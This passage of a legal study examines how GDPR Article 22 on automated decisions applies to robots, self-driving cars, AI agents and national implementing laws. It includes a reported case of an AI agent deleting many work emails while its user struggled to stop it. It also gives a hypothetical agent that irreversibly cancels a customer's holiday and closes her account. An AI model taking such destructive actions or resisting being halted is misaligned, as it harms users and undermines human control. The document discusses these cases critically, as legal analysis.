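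Legislators have paid more attention to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, than to the tendency to trust it too little. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming automation bias in the EU's AI legislation. A warning about this bias would have done little to help the professionals in Italy and Germany, who often rejected good advice and were still influenced by bad advice. They needed to know how accurate the model was and which reasons justified departing from its advice.

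### An individual right or a duty built into procedure

Lazcoz and de Hert argued in 2022 that Article 22 had become an "unenforceable second-class right", like the 1995 rule before it. A person can have the right to request a review and still get a poor one. The person affected also has to make the request, and those with the least time, money and confidence are least likely to do so. The computer scientist Reuben Binns points out that people complain when software wrongly refuses them something but hardly ever when it wrongly grants it, so reviewers see almost only wrongful refusals.

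Suppose a bank's software decides 10,000 applications, wrongly refusing 300 and wrongly accepting another 300. If one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants asks for a review, the reviewers see 30 of the 600 errors. If the bank instead had people reassess 500 decisions chosen at random, they would also find about 30 errors, but of both kinds, and the bank could estimate how often its software fails. The 270 wrongly refused applicants who didn't ask for a review might benefit if the bank then corrected the cause.

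Lazcoz and de Hert want human intervention to become part of a controller's general duty to comply with the GDPR and prove its compliance. The controller would plan the human review in its impact assessment, before introducing the system, and keep testing whether the reviewers make a difference. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, likewise finds that the law gives too little guidance on the quality of human oversight and its place in an organisation.

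Regulators have enforced the duty to explain automated decisions, so "unenforceable" now looks too strong. In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority announced in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it had fined a financial company EUR 492,000 for not adequately explaining, when asked, why its software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings. According to the law firm MTR Legal, the Berlin authority fined a bank that had sent only general information about its scoring when a customer with a high regular income asked a similar question. Also in September 2025, the Austrian authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870, whose automated score had led an energy supplier to turn a customer away. About 13 months after the complaint, it ordered both companies to disclose more, PPC Land reported.

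A regional court in Bremen awarded a man EUR 1,000 because an automated SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

But these cases concerned missing explanations or unlawful automation, and none tested how well a company had carried out a requested review. The closest example is from 2021, when the Italian authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho EUR 2.6 million, partly for not putting the Article 22(3) safeguards in place for its riders. That fine fits Lazcoz and de Hert's proposal rather well. The wording of Article 22(3) also supports the proposal, since the controller "shall implement suitable measures", of which the right to human intervention is only the minimum. A regulator can therefore already act against a company with no working review procedure,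 even if nobody has asked for a review.

A procedural duty would not solve every problem. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were part of the decision from the start, yet they did not prevent discrimination. A company can write an excellent impact assessment and then ignore it. A random check of bank data would not have revealed that the applicant in the example had just changed jobs, because only she could supply that fact. The duty is better at finding errors that affect many people, while the individual right is better at correcting errors about one person, so it would be a mistake to give up the right in exchange for the duty.

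The Commission's proposed data omnibus could weaken the individual's position by letting companies refuse access requests that serve a purpose other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four earlier workplace cases, including those of the Uber and Ola drivers. They concluded that workers would find it harder to obtain the information such claims depend on. An Uber driver who wants to know why software closed his account is nearly always in a dispute with the company too, so Uber could question the purpose of almost any request he made.

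## Applying the rule to machines that act in the physical world

The leading rulings on Article 22 deal with credit scores, drivers' accounts, pay and the allocation of work. None decides whether a machine's movement can be an automated decision, so applying Article 22 to robots and vehicles requires reasoning by analogy.

### Whether the machine processes personal data

Article 22 applies only if the machine processes personal data. Suppose a warehouse robot uses a laser scanner to detect shapes and stops for anything in its path, whether a person or a pallet. If nobody could identify the person from the scanner's signal, Article 22 does not apply, even if the robot seriously injures someone.

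It is harder to judge whether camera images are personal data. An expert opinion from the German foundation Stiftung Datenschutz (2021) argues that images of people are not personal data if identification is ruled out and a machine uses the images only to control its own movements. Its examples are a parking assistant that films a passer-by and a highly automated vehicle that uses its cameras only to drive. The opinion argues that neither case endangers the privacy of the people filmed.

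In 2018, however, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a dashcam recording of the other car in an accident, including its number plate, was personal data about that car's keeper. After a crash, the other party can ask the vehicle register who the keeper is. According to the Stiftung Datenschutz opinion, many commentators overlook that the ruling is limited to this situation. If that limitation matters, the same footage could be anonymous until an accident makes it personal data. An Austrian decision in the legal database JUSLINE also rests on the assumption that recognisable people in street images used for research into automated driving have interests that need protection. It allowed the applicants to share images only with scientific institutions doing similar research, and only if those people's interests did not outweigh the research.

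Whether a pedestrian can be identified depends largely on what the machine stores. Nobody has a realistic chance of identifying her if a car overwrites each image after a fraction of a second. But if the car sends its recordings to the manufacturer for training, the manufacturer has an image of her face and a record of where and when she was filmed.

But storing images only briefly does not settle the question if the software also assesses people. In 2016 and 2017 the German supermarket chain Real filmed customers at the checkout, estimated their age and sex, and chose advertisements to suit them. The company said it kept the images for only 150 milliseconds. The Stiftung Datenschutz opinion calls this a difficult borderline case, because nobody identified the customers but the software clearly assessed them. A car that slows down more for children than for adults would also be estimating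 people's ages, though to protect them.

For Article 22, the natural time to ask whether someone is identifiable is when the software makes its choice. A police report may name a pedestrian an hour after a self-driving car hits them, but that hardly makes the car's earlier swerve a decision about an identifiable person. The pedestrian could reply that an operator that records footage to investigate accidents expects to learn the names of the people involved.

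### Whether a movement is a decision

The Stiftung Datenschutz opinion adopts a definition of an algorithmic decision from a study by German computer scientists and lawyers: a process in which an algorithm chooses one action from several, using qualitative and quantitative attributes. A self-driving car does this constantly when it chooses between braking, swerving and carrying on. The broad reading of "decision" in the SCHUFA judgment could also cover a machine's movements.

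It is harder to say that the machine's movement is a decision about someone. Djeffal notes that commentators disagree about much of the meaning of "decision" but agree that it must relate to individuals. European cities introduced traffic signal systems in the 1950s, and Thouvenin and colleagues recall that lawyers were soon debating the legal nature of these systems' decisions. Djeffal counts modern systems that impose speed limits or overtaking bans among those that take real-life decisions. But a red light stops whoever arrives, while a bollard that stays up because its camera has found a resident's number plate on a list of unpaid fees stops her in particular, which is much closer to refusing her a loan.

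Article 22 can apply to a machine even if its output is physical. The Stiftung Datenschutz opinion discusses whether the provision covers a cash machine that checks a customer's card and code and then pays out. A customer who receives her money has nothing to contest, but if the machine keeps her card because software has flagged possible fraud, this is an ordinary refusal, and it makes little difference that she learned of it from a machine.

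### Injury and blocked passage as significant effects

A broken leg affects a person at least as much as a refused loan. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by the Spanish regulator AEPD, repeats the 2018 guidelines' criteria for a significant effect, such as a prolonged impact. Regulators developed these criteria for loans, jobs and benefits, but an injury that keeps a pedestrian off work for three months easily meets them.

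The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, so a pedestrian's family cannot exercise her Article 22 rights after a fatal collision unless national law lets them.

Blocking someone's way is usually too minor to count as a significant effect. A delivery robot that makes a pedestrian step aside delays her by five seconds. If a robot stands on a ramp for 20 minutes and a wheelchair user misses a hospital appointment, the effect on him may be serious. He would still have to show that the robot took a decision about him, when it probably just stopped because its route was blocked. Djeffal describes a broader approach to significance, based on whether a system can alter people's behaviour. That could cover robots that regularly force pedestrians off a pavement, but it would not settle whom the decision concerns.

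### Manufacturer, operator or owner

If a machine's movement meets the conditions of Article 22, someone other than the software must answer for it as the controller. According to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, the UK regulator emphasises that AI agents have no legal personality and that organisations remain responsible.

The controller of a commercial fleet is fairly easy to identify. A company that runs 200 robotaxis decides why and how they process data, so it is the controller even if another firm wrote the software. The AEPD likewise observes that a controller has influenced what an AI agent does, if only by choosing to use it.

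It is harder to identify the controller when a machine is privately owned. The owner of a self-driving car chooses the destination but cannot influence how the car responds to a cyclist. The manufacturer wrote the driving software but may never receive the data. The EDPB's guidelines on connected vehicles encourage manufacturers to keep data inside the car, which is good for privacy but weakens the case for treating the manufacturer as a controller. The manufacturer could still be one, because the Court of Justice has held that joint controllers need not all have access to the data.

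The owner might claim the GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice refused this exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath outside. A self-driving car films far more public space, so the exemption probably doesn't cover its owner on the road. He would then owe the cyclist human intervention even though he can't change the software.

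A robot that stays inside the home is more likely to be exempt from the GDPR, but only for the household's own use. Under Recital 18, the regulation still applies to companies that process data as controllers or processors in providing such devices.

### A legal ground for decisions about bystanders

Unlike a passenger, a pedestrian has no contract with a robotaxi's operator, and the operator cannot obtain her explicit consent before the car passes her. Authorisation by law is therefore the only exception that could apply to decisions about her.

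*Vertrauenswürdige IT für autonome Kfz* (2023), a German study of autonomous cars, discusses the possible grounds for processing their data under Article 6, including consent, a contract, a statute and legitimate interests. Legitimate interests would be the natural ground for filming the street, but Article 22 has no exception for legitimate interests or for protecting someone's life.

Vellinga and Mulder (2020), in *Automated Decision-making in Automated Driving*, consider a car with cameras that monitor its driver. The car pulls over and stops if the driver falls asleep or is drunk. Article 22 fits this stop much better than a swerve, because the data are personal and the software assesses the driver's condition. Vellinga and Mulder object that Article 22's exceptions focus on the individual's rights rather than the general interest in road safety, although the European Convention on Human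 Rights obliges states to protect people on the roads. If the car relied on the driver's consent, for instance, she could withdraw it when she was too drunk to drive.

Legislators could solve this by authorising such decisions, but a statute that only admits driverless cars to public roads may not be enough. If a car recognises a wheelchair and waits longer for its user, it may be basing a decision on health data. The law authorising that decision would then also have to serve a substantial public interest.

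On a wide reading of Article 22, a car's movements around pedestrians could count as decisions under that article. If they do and no law authorises them, the operator breaks the GDPR even when the car drives perfectly.

### 1.8 seconds and one month

A car travelling at 50 km/h takes about 1.8 seconds to reach a pedestrian who steps into the road 25 metres ahead. A controller normally has a month to respond to a request for human intervention, so the response would come too late to prevent a collision.

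Even a very fast human could make the outcome worse. Suppose the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a realistic figure for a dry road, and needs 12 metres to stop. If the software reacts within 0.2 seconds, the car travels three metres before braking and stops ten metres short of the pedestrian. If a remote operator needs 1.5 seconds to look at a screen and approve the braking, the car travels 21 metres before braking and hits her at about 40 km/h.

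Before the car sets off, engineers decide how it should react when someone steps into the road, test that response, and can refuse to release a version that brakes too late. They do this for all future pedestrians rather than for one in particular, so it is not the human intervention that Article 22(3) describes. But Djeffal reads Article 22 as a duty to build people's rights, freedoms and interests into the design of an automated system. On his reading, the measures listed in paragraph 3 are only a minimum, and the operator must look for whatever would protect people effectively. For a car, that would mostly mean careful design and testing.

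A person can intervene during the act only if the machine is slow enough and can be reached. A delivery robot moving at 6 km/h takes 15 seconds to cover 25 metres, which may be enough time for an operator to stop it. Software can be harder to stop than a robot. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (July 2026), a note by the French regulator (CNIL) and France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum), recounts how an employee of a large technology company had trouble remotely stopping her AI agent while it deleted many of her work emails. The note recommends giving users an emergency stop button.

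After a machine has acted, a human can reconsider what happened but may be unable to undo it. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg, contesting the decision can still correct a log that wrongly records that she ran into the road, before an insurer relies on it. An explanation may reveal that the software mistook her for a shadow, which would help her claim compensation and might lead the operator to fix the fault. These remedies depend on records, so if the car has overwritten its data, there may be nothing left to review.

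A reviewer should also be careful with hindsight. According to the Stiftung Datenschutz opinion, a court uses all available knowledge, including what became known later, to establish whether a decision was wrong, but fault depends on whether the error was recognisable at the time. Suppose a car swerves to avoid a cardboard box that its sensors could not distinguish from a child. The swerve was unnecessary, but it may have been the right choice on the data the car had. On the prevailing German view, a machine cannot be at fault, so a claimant who has to prove fault must show that the people behind the machine were at fault.

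### Example: a self-driving car swerves

A robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h when a child runs into the road. The car swerves, misses the child and breaks a cyclist's arm. The operator has kept the last 30 seconds of video.

No human took part, the software chose between several actions, and the effect on the cyclist is serious. But the car would have swerved in the same way whoever had been riding the bicycle. When a danger to human life is unavoidable, Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving forbids the software from weighing lives by personal characteristics. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) examines how far the act regulates such choices. It also traces how the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, influenced the ethics commission whose report preceded the act.

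The swerve is therefore probably not an Article 22 decision about the cyclist. This is an inference from the requirement that a decision concern an identifiable person, and a court could disagree if the car had recognised him. The law is much clearer on the stored video, which is personal data once the operator can connect it with the cyclist. He can then ask for a copy.

Article 22(3) would add little for him anyway. An employee could watch the recording and agree that the car should have braked, but could no longer change the decision. A claim for damages under traffic or product liability law would help him more.

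### Example: a security robot refuses entry

Suppose a security robot at the entrance to a shopping centre compares visitors' faces with a list of banned people and keeps the door locked when it finds a match. It wrongly matches a woman who needs to go to the pharmacy. If the centre has 10,000 visitors a day and the robot makes this mistake with one in 1,000, it wrongly turns away ten people a day.

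The robot uses biometric data to identify people, the shopping centre is the controller, and the door is locked to keep this woman out. The robot took her for someone else, but inaccurate data about a person can still be personal data. Thouvenin and colleagues cite decisions on job interviews and online prices as typical automated decisions. A refusal at a door differs from these mainly in how the person learns of it.

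It is less certain that the effect is significant. If a guard lets her in after two minutes, the mistake is only a nuisance. If the town's only pharmacy is inside, or 30 other shopping centres use the same list, the mistake could shut her out of much of everyday life, and the effect would very likely be significant.

In that case the centre would have no obvious ground for its decision. A contract is not enough for biometric data, and her consent is not freely given if she can only enter by passing the robot. The centre would need a specific law that allows the decision. Alternatively, it could have the robot alert a guard and leave the door open until he has compared the faces himself. Ten false alarms a day, at two minutes each, would take him 20 minutes, plus the time for genuine matches.

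Facial data used in this way is clearly special category data, and if Article 22 applies, the decision clearly needs one of the grounds in Article 22(4). Treating a locked door as a decision is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the robot keeps the person out just as a written ban would.

### Example: a care robot withholds medication

In a nursing home, a robot brings residents their tablets. At 8 a.m. it refuses to give a man his medication for Parkinson's disease because its camera system wrongly recorded him as having taken a tablet at 7.30, when he had dropped it on the floor. Without the medication, he may soon have difficulty moving and swallowing.

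The robot identifies the patient, uses data about his health and decides whether to hand over the tablet. Withholding it resembles a bank's refusal of a loan, though it may seem less like an act than a swerve does. The seriousness of the effect depends on the medicine. A vitamin tablet can wait until lunchtime, but a missed dose for Parkinson's disease can quickly leave a patient unable to look after himself.

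Article 9 allows carers to use health data for treatment without the patient's explicit consent, but under Article 22(4) an automated decision cannot rely on this ground or on the protection of someone's vital interests. The nursing home would need either the man's explicit consent, which he may be unable to give if he has dementia, or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Involving a nurse would be simpler. The robot could alert her as soon as it withholds a tablet, and she could find it on the floor and give the man his dose ten minutes late. If nobody reads the alert until evening, the intervention comes too late, though still weeks before the GDPR's deadline.

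The care robot is one of the strongest cases for applying Article 22 to machines that act in the physical world. The limits on using health data follow directly from the text. Treating a withheld dose as a decision with a similarly significant effect still requires an inference, but it is hard to see why a delayed loan should count if a missed dose does not.

The position changes if the man's daughter buys the same robot for his home, because the household exemption may cover her. It would not cover a company that monitors the robot and decides for itself how to use the data.

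### Example: a warehouse system sets the pace and dismisses a worker

A warehouse system sends robots carrying shelves to each worker and sets how fast the worker must pick items from them. One worker's target is 100 items an hour over a shift of seven and a half hours. One afternoon she spends 45 minutes helping a colleague who has fallen off a ladder, which brings her average for the shift down to 90. The system records her third missed target and sends her a dismissal letter.

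The dismissal is the easiest of the five examples because it ends a contract, it rests on data about one worker, and no human took part in the decision. Thouvenin and colleagues list termination of employment among the most prominent examples of automated decisions. The employer is unlikely to qualify for an exception, because a manager could easily read the file before the letter goes out and an employee can rarely consent freely. Human intervention also works well, because a manager who asks what happened that afternoon can withdraw the letter and pay any lost wages.

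The pace is harder to classify. A target shared by everyone in the warehouse is a general rule. But if the system raises this worker's target from 90 to 100 because she reached 100 last week, while her colleague's stays at 90, that is a decision about her. One increase may not affect her much, but a year of increases could cost her bonuses and injure her back. The Italian authority's decision on Deliveroo, which looked at the effect of a ranking over time, supports considering the increases together, though extending its reasoning from income to physical strain is an inference.

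Reinstating the worker after a successful challenge to her dismissal would not heal her injured back. The employer should therefore have someone review the pace while she is still healthy, rather than wait until she contests a dismissal.

### Example: an AI agent cancels a holiday

The AEPD describes an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. The agent can plan several steps, use other programs and take actions such as sending a message or making a payment. It can do something irreversible as quickly as a robot can, even though it has no body.

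Regulators have addressed AI agents more directly than robots. In a note, CNIL and CIANum accept that an agent's decisions can sometimes fall under Article 22, and recommend more specific guidance for individual sectors. Inside Privacy's *Automated Decision-Making* points out that the note is exploratory and does not set definitive regulatory expectations.

The AEPD stresses that an agent does not always make automated decisions in the sense of Article 22. Its example is an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries matched to their declared interests. It also considers actions that create risks without being Article 22 decisions, such as emailing someone's personal data to a third party. Companies should manage these risks and make certain actions reversible from the outset. According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the guide calls for particular attention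 to irreversible actions and careful assessment of indirect effects on people.

Suppose a travel company's AI agent suspects payment fraud, cancels a customer's EUR 900 holiday two days before departure and closes her account. The cancellation ends a contract, so it has a legal effect, and the company is the controller. The company would struggle to show that the agent had to cancel without an employee's involvement, since it could suspend the booking for an hour while someone checked the payment. Unless the company has another ground for automating the decision, the cancellation infringes Article 22. The same tests apply whether or not the software is called an agent.

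The customer can ask for human intervention, but an employee who replies three weeks later can only apologise and refund her. If the hotel has resold the room, even a reply the next morning may be too late. CNIL and CIANum suggest classifying an agent's possible actions by risk and requiring human approval where the risk justifies it. For example, the travel company could let the agent suspend bookings by itself but require an employee to approve cancellations. CNIL and CIANum also want users to be able to trace which data, agents and outside services contributed to an action, and in what order. Without such a record, the employee may not be able to find out why the agent suspected fraud.

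Suppose the customer instead uses her own agent. She asks it to clear her calendar for next week, and it cancels the holiday. The legal effect is the same, but the travel company has only carried out what looked like her instruction. The AEPD's guide does not settle whether Article 22 applies, because it does not cover agents in the domestic sphere. Helbing's view that people are not subject to the decisions of systems they control suggests that it does not apply.

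That view is less convincing the less control she actually has. CNIL and CIANum point out that an agent may draw on stored memories and connected services without her noticing, and may take actions that have legal effects for her. If the agent's provider decides how it uses her data, the provider may be a controller, and she could argue that she was subject to a decision by the provider's system. The question remains open, and CNIL and CIANum suggest that the EDPB write recommendations specifically for AI agents.

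### Purposive reading or safety law

The case for applying Article 22 to physical acts rests largely on the article's purpose. Thouvenin and colleagues explain that the Court of Justice considers a provision's wording, context and purpose, and often prefers a reading that makes it effective in practice. Since the SCHUFA ruling, companies cannot avoid Article 22 by dividing a process between them, and they should not be able to avoid it by having a machine lock a door instead of sending a letter of refusal. Djeffal's reading also addresses the problem of time, because an operator that cannot offer useful intervention after the act would have to protect people through the machine's design.

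This argument is less persuasive for collisions, because the gap in legal protection that the Court relied on in the SCHUFA case is much smaller there. A pedestrian who breaks her leg in a collision with a self-driving car can already claim compensation under other laws, and a right to have an employee reconsider the car's path would not improve her position much.

Those who would leave physical machines to safety law can also argue that a wide reading of Article 22 has odd results. A pedestrian would have more rights if a car recognises faces than if it only detects obstacles, although either car could injure her. A manufacturer could avoid Article 22 by fitting cruder sensors, which might make the car more dangerous. Safety law protects the pedestrian whether or not anyone can identify her, and it applies before the car is on the road.

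A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2020) described modern autonomous vehicles as, in effect, robots and called for a balance between the data processing needed for safe operation and users' privacy. On that view, data protection law limits what the car may record, while other rules govern how it should drive. The legal scholar Tamo-Larrieux, in *Decision-Making by Machines*, finds that for automated decisions more broadly, the remedies in data protection law complement one another but do not fully cure the side effects of automation, particularly those that affect society as a whole.

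However, safety law does little to help the woman at the shopping centre. The robot did not injure her, and a machine that makes one false match in 1,000 may well meet its technical specification. She needs to know why the door stayed locked and to reach someone who can remove the false match. The dismissed warehouse worker and the customer whose holiday disappeared are in much the same position.

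The best test therefore seems to be whether the machine treats someone in a particular way because of data about that person. If it does, Article 22 should apply even when the result is a physical movement. This test would cover the security robot, the care robot, the dismissal and the travel company's agent, and would leave the swerving robotaxi to safety law. It fits the requirement that a decision concern an identifiable person, and it does not make every driverless car unlawful.

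A car that stops because its driver seems drunk is a difficult case. It acts on data about her, so Article 22 could apply if the effect is serious enough, but asking for her consent would defeat the purpose of stopping her. Legislators could authorise the car to stop without her consent, and require a human to check the reading before anyone uses it to suspend her licence or raise her insurance premium.

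## How Member States have extended the rule

The GDPR lets national parliaments permit automated decisions that Article 22 would otherwise forbid, add safeguards, or regulate decisions in which software only gives a human a recommendation. France has done all three, while many other states have added no rules of their own.

### The room the GDPR leaves

The exception for decisions authorised by law gives states the most freedom, but other articles give them some too. Article 9(4) lets them add conditions for using genetic, biometric and health data, so a parliament could restrict the face-matching robot at the shopping centre more tightly than the GDPR does. Article 88 allows more specific rules on employees' data, by statute or collective agreement. Article 23, by contrast, lets states restrict people's rights, including those in Article 22, for aims such as public security and taxation,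 if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

The Court of Justice reviews how Member States use these opening clauses. In March 2023 it considered a provision on employee data from the German state of Hesse, in a dispute about livestreaming teachers' lessons. It held that a rule under Article 88 must protect employees' interests and add something specific to the field, not merely repeat the GDPR.

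A Member State probably could not remove the word "solely" from the rule for every lender and landlord. A regulation is meant to set one rule for the whole EU, and none of these provisions allows a national parliament to replace the threshold in Article 22 across the private sector. But a state can use administrative law to decide how its own authorities treat citizens, without changing Article 22. Most of the rules that cover partly automated decisions come from such administrative law or from EU legislation for a single sector.

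### Malgieri's comparison of national laws

In a 2019 study, the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri compared the laws that implemented the GDPR. The study covers prohibition, exceptions and safeguards, according to We Count's catalogue entry on it, *Automated Decision-Making in the EU Member States*. Malgieri found specific rules on automated decisions in only nine countries: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and the United Kingdom.

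Most of the nine Member States relied on the safeguards already listed in Article 22(3). Malgieri considered three approaches more innovative. Ireland and the United Kingdom regulated the procedure for human intervention, for instance by requiring the controller to respond to the person's objections. France and Hungary gave people a right to understand the decision. Slovenia wanted controllers to assess the effect of automated decisions on human rights.

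Several of these findings are out of date. The United Kingdom has left the EU and rewritten its rule. Slovenia did not adopt its main GDPR act until December 2022, so Malgieri's account describes a proposal, not the law in force. Finland, which was not among the nine, introduced detailed rules for its authorities in 2023. The Court of Justice has also recognised a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which gives people throughout the EU much of what only France and Hungary stood out for offering in 2019. French law still goes further because its duty to explain also covers decisions that a human signs.

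### France: decisions a computer may take

France amended its 1978 data protection act on 20 June 2018 to fit the GDPR. The rule on automated decisions is now in Article 47, whose first paragraph still reflects the concerns of the 1970s. No court may base a decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of their personality. That paragraph does not include the word "solely", so the ban applies even if a judge also reads the file.

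For other decisions, Article 47 follows the GDPR's prohibition and repeats the contract and consent exceptions. It makes both exceptions conditional on the company disclosing, if the person asks, the rules of the processing and the main features of how it applied them, except for secrets protected by law.

The larger change concerned public authorities. Before 2018, French law prohibited them from taking such decisions by computer alone. Article 47 now allows them to make individual administrative decisions without human involvement, as long as they don't use sensitive data and meet several conditions. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and since July 2020 a fully automated decision without that statement has been void. It must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to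 them.

The human safeguard comes when someone appeals to the authority against a decision. Article 47 forbids the authority to decide that appeal by automated processing alone. But under French administrative law, an appeal that the authority leaves unanswered for two months counts as rejected, so a person can lose without any official having opened the file, although they can still go to court.

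### France: decisions a human signs

A separate duty applies when an algorithm contributes to a decision but an official makes the final choice. Parliament introduced it in the Digital Republic Act of 2016, and it is now in Article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration. An authority that takes an individual decision "on the basis of" algorithmic processing must say so in the decision and tell the person that they can ask for the rules that define the processing.

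A 2017 decree lists what the authority must then disclose: how and to what extent the algorithm contributed to the decision, the data it processed and their sources, the parameters and weights applied to the person concerned, and the operations it performed. This list is more precise than the GDPR's requirement of "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Suppose a city has 300 nursery places and 900 applicants. Software gives each family points, and a committee reviews the ranking and signs the list. The last family to get a place has 52 points, and a family with 45 is refused. To rely on Article 22, this family would first have to show that the committee hardly influenced the result. The French code requires the refusal itself to mention the software and lets the family ask for its points. The family then learns that it did not get the ten points for having a sibling at the same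 nursery, because its older child was missing from the file. With those points, it would have had 55 and a place.

Parliament has limited the duty in important areas. Authorities do not have to mention an algorithm if doing so would endanger interests such as national defence, public security or the detection of offences. The exception for detecting offences is broad enough to let authorities conceal much of the software they use to find benefit and tax fraud, where a wrong suspicion can do the most harm. Parliament also exempted universities that use algorithms to sort applicants on Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted that exemption, but only if each institution publishes its criteria after the admissions round and states how far it used algorithms.

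### The Constitutional Council and self-learning algorithms

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, examined the new rule for public authorities on 12 June 2018. Senators had argued that authorities would hand their rule-making power to algorithms they could not understand. The Council upheld the rule but read strict limits into it.

It held that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm to take a decision if the algorithm can revise the rules it applies without the controller's supervision and approval. This follows from the duty to explain, because an official can't be sure which rule led to a refusal if the software has since changed its own rules.

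An authority could still use machine learning under the Council's limit if it trained a model on past cases, tested it, froze it and approved each new version, because the model would not then be revising its own rules. The authority would still have to explain every individual result in detail, which is easy for a points system and hard for a large neural network. The limit does not apply when an official makes the decision with the help of a self-learning system, or when a bank uses one to decide on loans.

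The Council added that an authority may not take decisions with an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. An authority can therefore use fraud detection software without giving notice, but it cannot replace the official with that software. This seems a sensible compromise, though it only works if the official does more than confirm the software's findings.

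### Germany

Germany has used its discretion more narrowly. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act permits insurers to decide claims automatically in two situations. In the first, the insurer grants the request, so the person has nothing to contest. In the second, it applies binding rules on fees for medical treatment. If it then pays less than the person claimed, it must offer human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the result, and it must tell the person about these rights when it announces the decision. The insurer may use health data in both situations.

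The first situation is useful because an injured person often has no contract with the insurer. A pedestrian with a broken leg claims from the car's liability insurer, so the contract exception may not cover her claim. Section 37 lets the insurer use software to pay her in full within minutes. If the insurer wants to refuse, a human should decide, because section 37 covers refusals only in disputes about treatment fees.

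Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets a public authority issue an administrative act entirely by machine if a law permits this and the authority has no discretion and no margin of assessment. Software may therefore calculate a fixed fee, but not decide whether a demonstration is too dangerous. Separate provisions for tax and social security allow full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the case.

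Under the tax rules, a taxpayer can take her case out of the fully automated process by entering an explanation in a free text field of the tax return. A human then reviews her case before the decision rather than after it. This works better than Article 22(3) for someone who already knows that her case is unusual, but it doesn't help a taxpayer who only notices a mistake when the assessment arrives. She must file an objection, which an official examines.

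For other administrative acts, an objection is not always available. Some German states, including Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia, have abolished it for many kinds of decision, so people there must go straight to court. Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention by the controller, and it is questionable whether being able to sue before a human judge is an adequate substitute.

### The Netherlands

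The Netherlands has the broadest exception of the countries compared here. Article 40 of its act implementing the GDPR allows a controller to automate a decision if this is necessary to comply with a legal obligation or to perform a task in the public interest, unless the decision is based on profiling. Private controllers satisfy the duty to provide safeguards if they offer the three rights in Article 22(3) of the GDPR. Authorities must also take suitable measures, and people can normally object to an authority's decisions under general administrative law.

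The exception suits decisions such as a fine calculated from a speed camera reading. But it is so general that people can barely tell from it which decisions to expect. Article 22(2)(b) requires a law that authorises the decision, and one could argue that a clause covering every public task does not authorise any particular decision.

The childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, shows the limits of excluding profiling as a safeguard. A risk model selected applications for checking and used foreign nationality as one sign of risk. Because officials then examined the selected files, the administration could argue that no decision was solely automated. A rule like the French one, which applies to any decision with an algorithmic basis, would have fitted this case better, although the French exception for detecting offences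 might still have kept the model hidden.

### Ireland and Hungary

Section 57 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 allows an automated decision that legislation authorises or requires. As in Germany, the controller needs no further safeguards if it grants the person's request. Otherwise it must enable the person to make representations, request human intervention and request an appeal. The legislature listed the appeal separately, which suggests that an appeal is more than a second look by the same office, but the section does not require an independent body to hear it.

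Hungary's information act lets people ask for the methods and criteria behind an automated decision and request human review. Since the 2018 amendments, most of the act has governed police, defence and national security data, which the GDPR does not cover. It therefore seems to add little to Article 22 in ordinary cases.

Hungary's 2016 code of administrative procedure is more relevant to most people. As adopted, it allowed an authority to decide automatically if legislation permitted this, the authority had all the data when the application arrived, the decision required no discretion and nobody had an opposing interest. If the decision could not be appealed, a person unhappy with it had five days to ask the authority to start again in a full procedure. That is a more complete remedy than a review of the old decision, but five days is very little time to find out what went wrong and make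 the request.

### Finland's rules for public authorities

Finland's rules apply to public authorities and have been in force since 1 May 2023. The Parliamentary Ombudsman had found in 2019 that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked a proper basis in law, and parliament's constitutional committee had raised similar concerns.

Under chapter 8b of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment, or if an official has already assessed the points that do. The software must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance from the law and settled practice. This excludes a system that has learned its own rules from past cases. Finnish law is therefore stricter than the position of the French Constitutional Council, whose wording leaves room for a trained model that the authority has approved.

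The person must be able to have the decision corrected free of charge, and the authority may not automate that second decision. This condition does not apply if the authority grants everything the person asked for and nobody else is affected. The authority must also state in the decision that it was made automatically. A related act on information management requires the authority to test the system, monitor its quality and document who is responsible before putting it into use.

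This comes close to the procedural duty that Lazcoz and de Hert want, since people check the rules before they affect any citizen. Sweden took a far simpler approach. Its 2018 Administrative Procedure Act lists automation among the ways an authority may take a decision, without excluding cases that need judgment.

### The laws compared

| Law | People covered | Do partly automated decisions count? | Human safeguard |
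|---|---|---|---|
| France, public authorities | Anyone who receives an individual administrative decision | Yes, for notice and explanation | Authority may not decide an appeal by software alone |
| Germany, insurance | People claiming under an insurance policy | No | Intervention, hearing and contest if the insurer cuts a claim under treatment fee rules |
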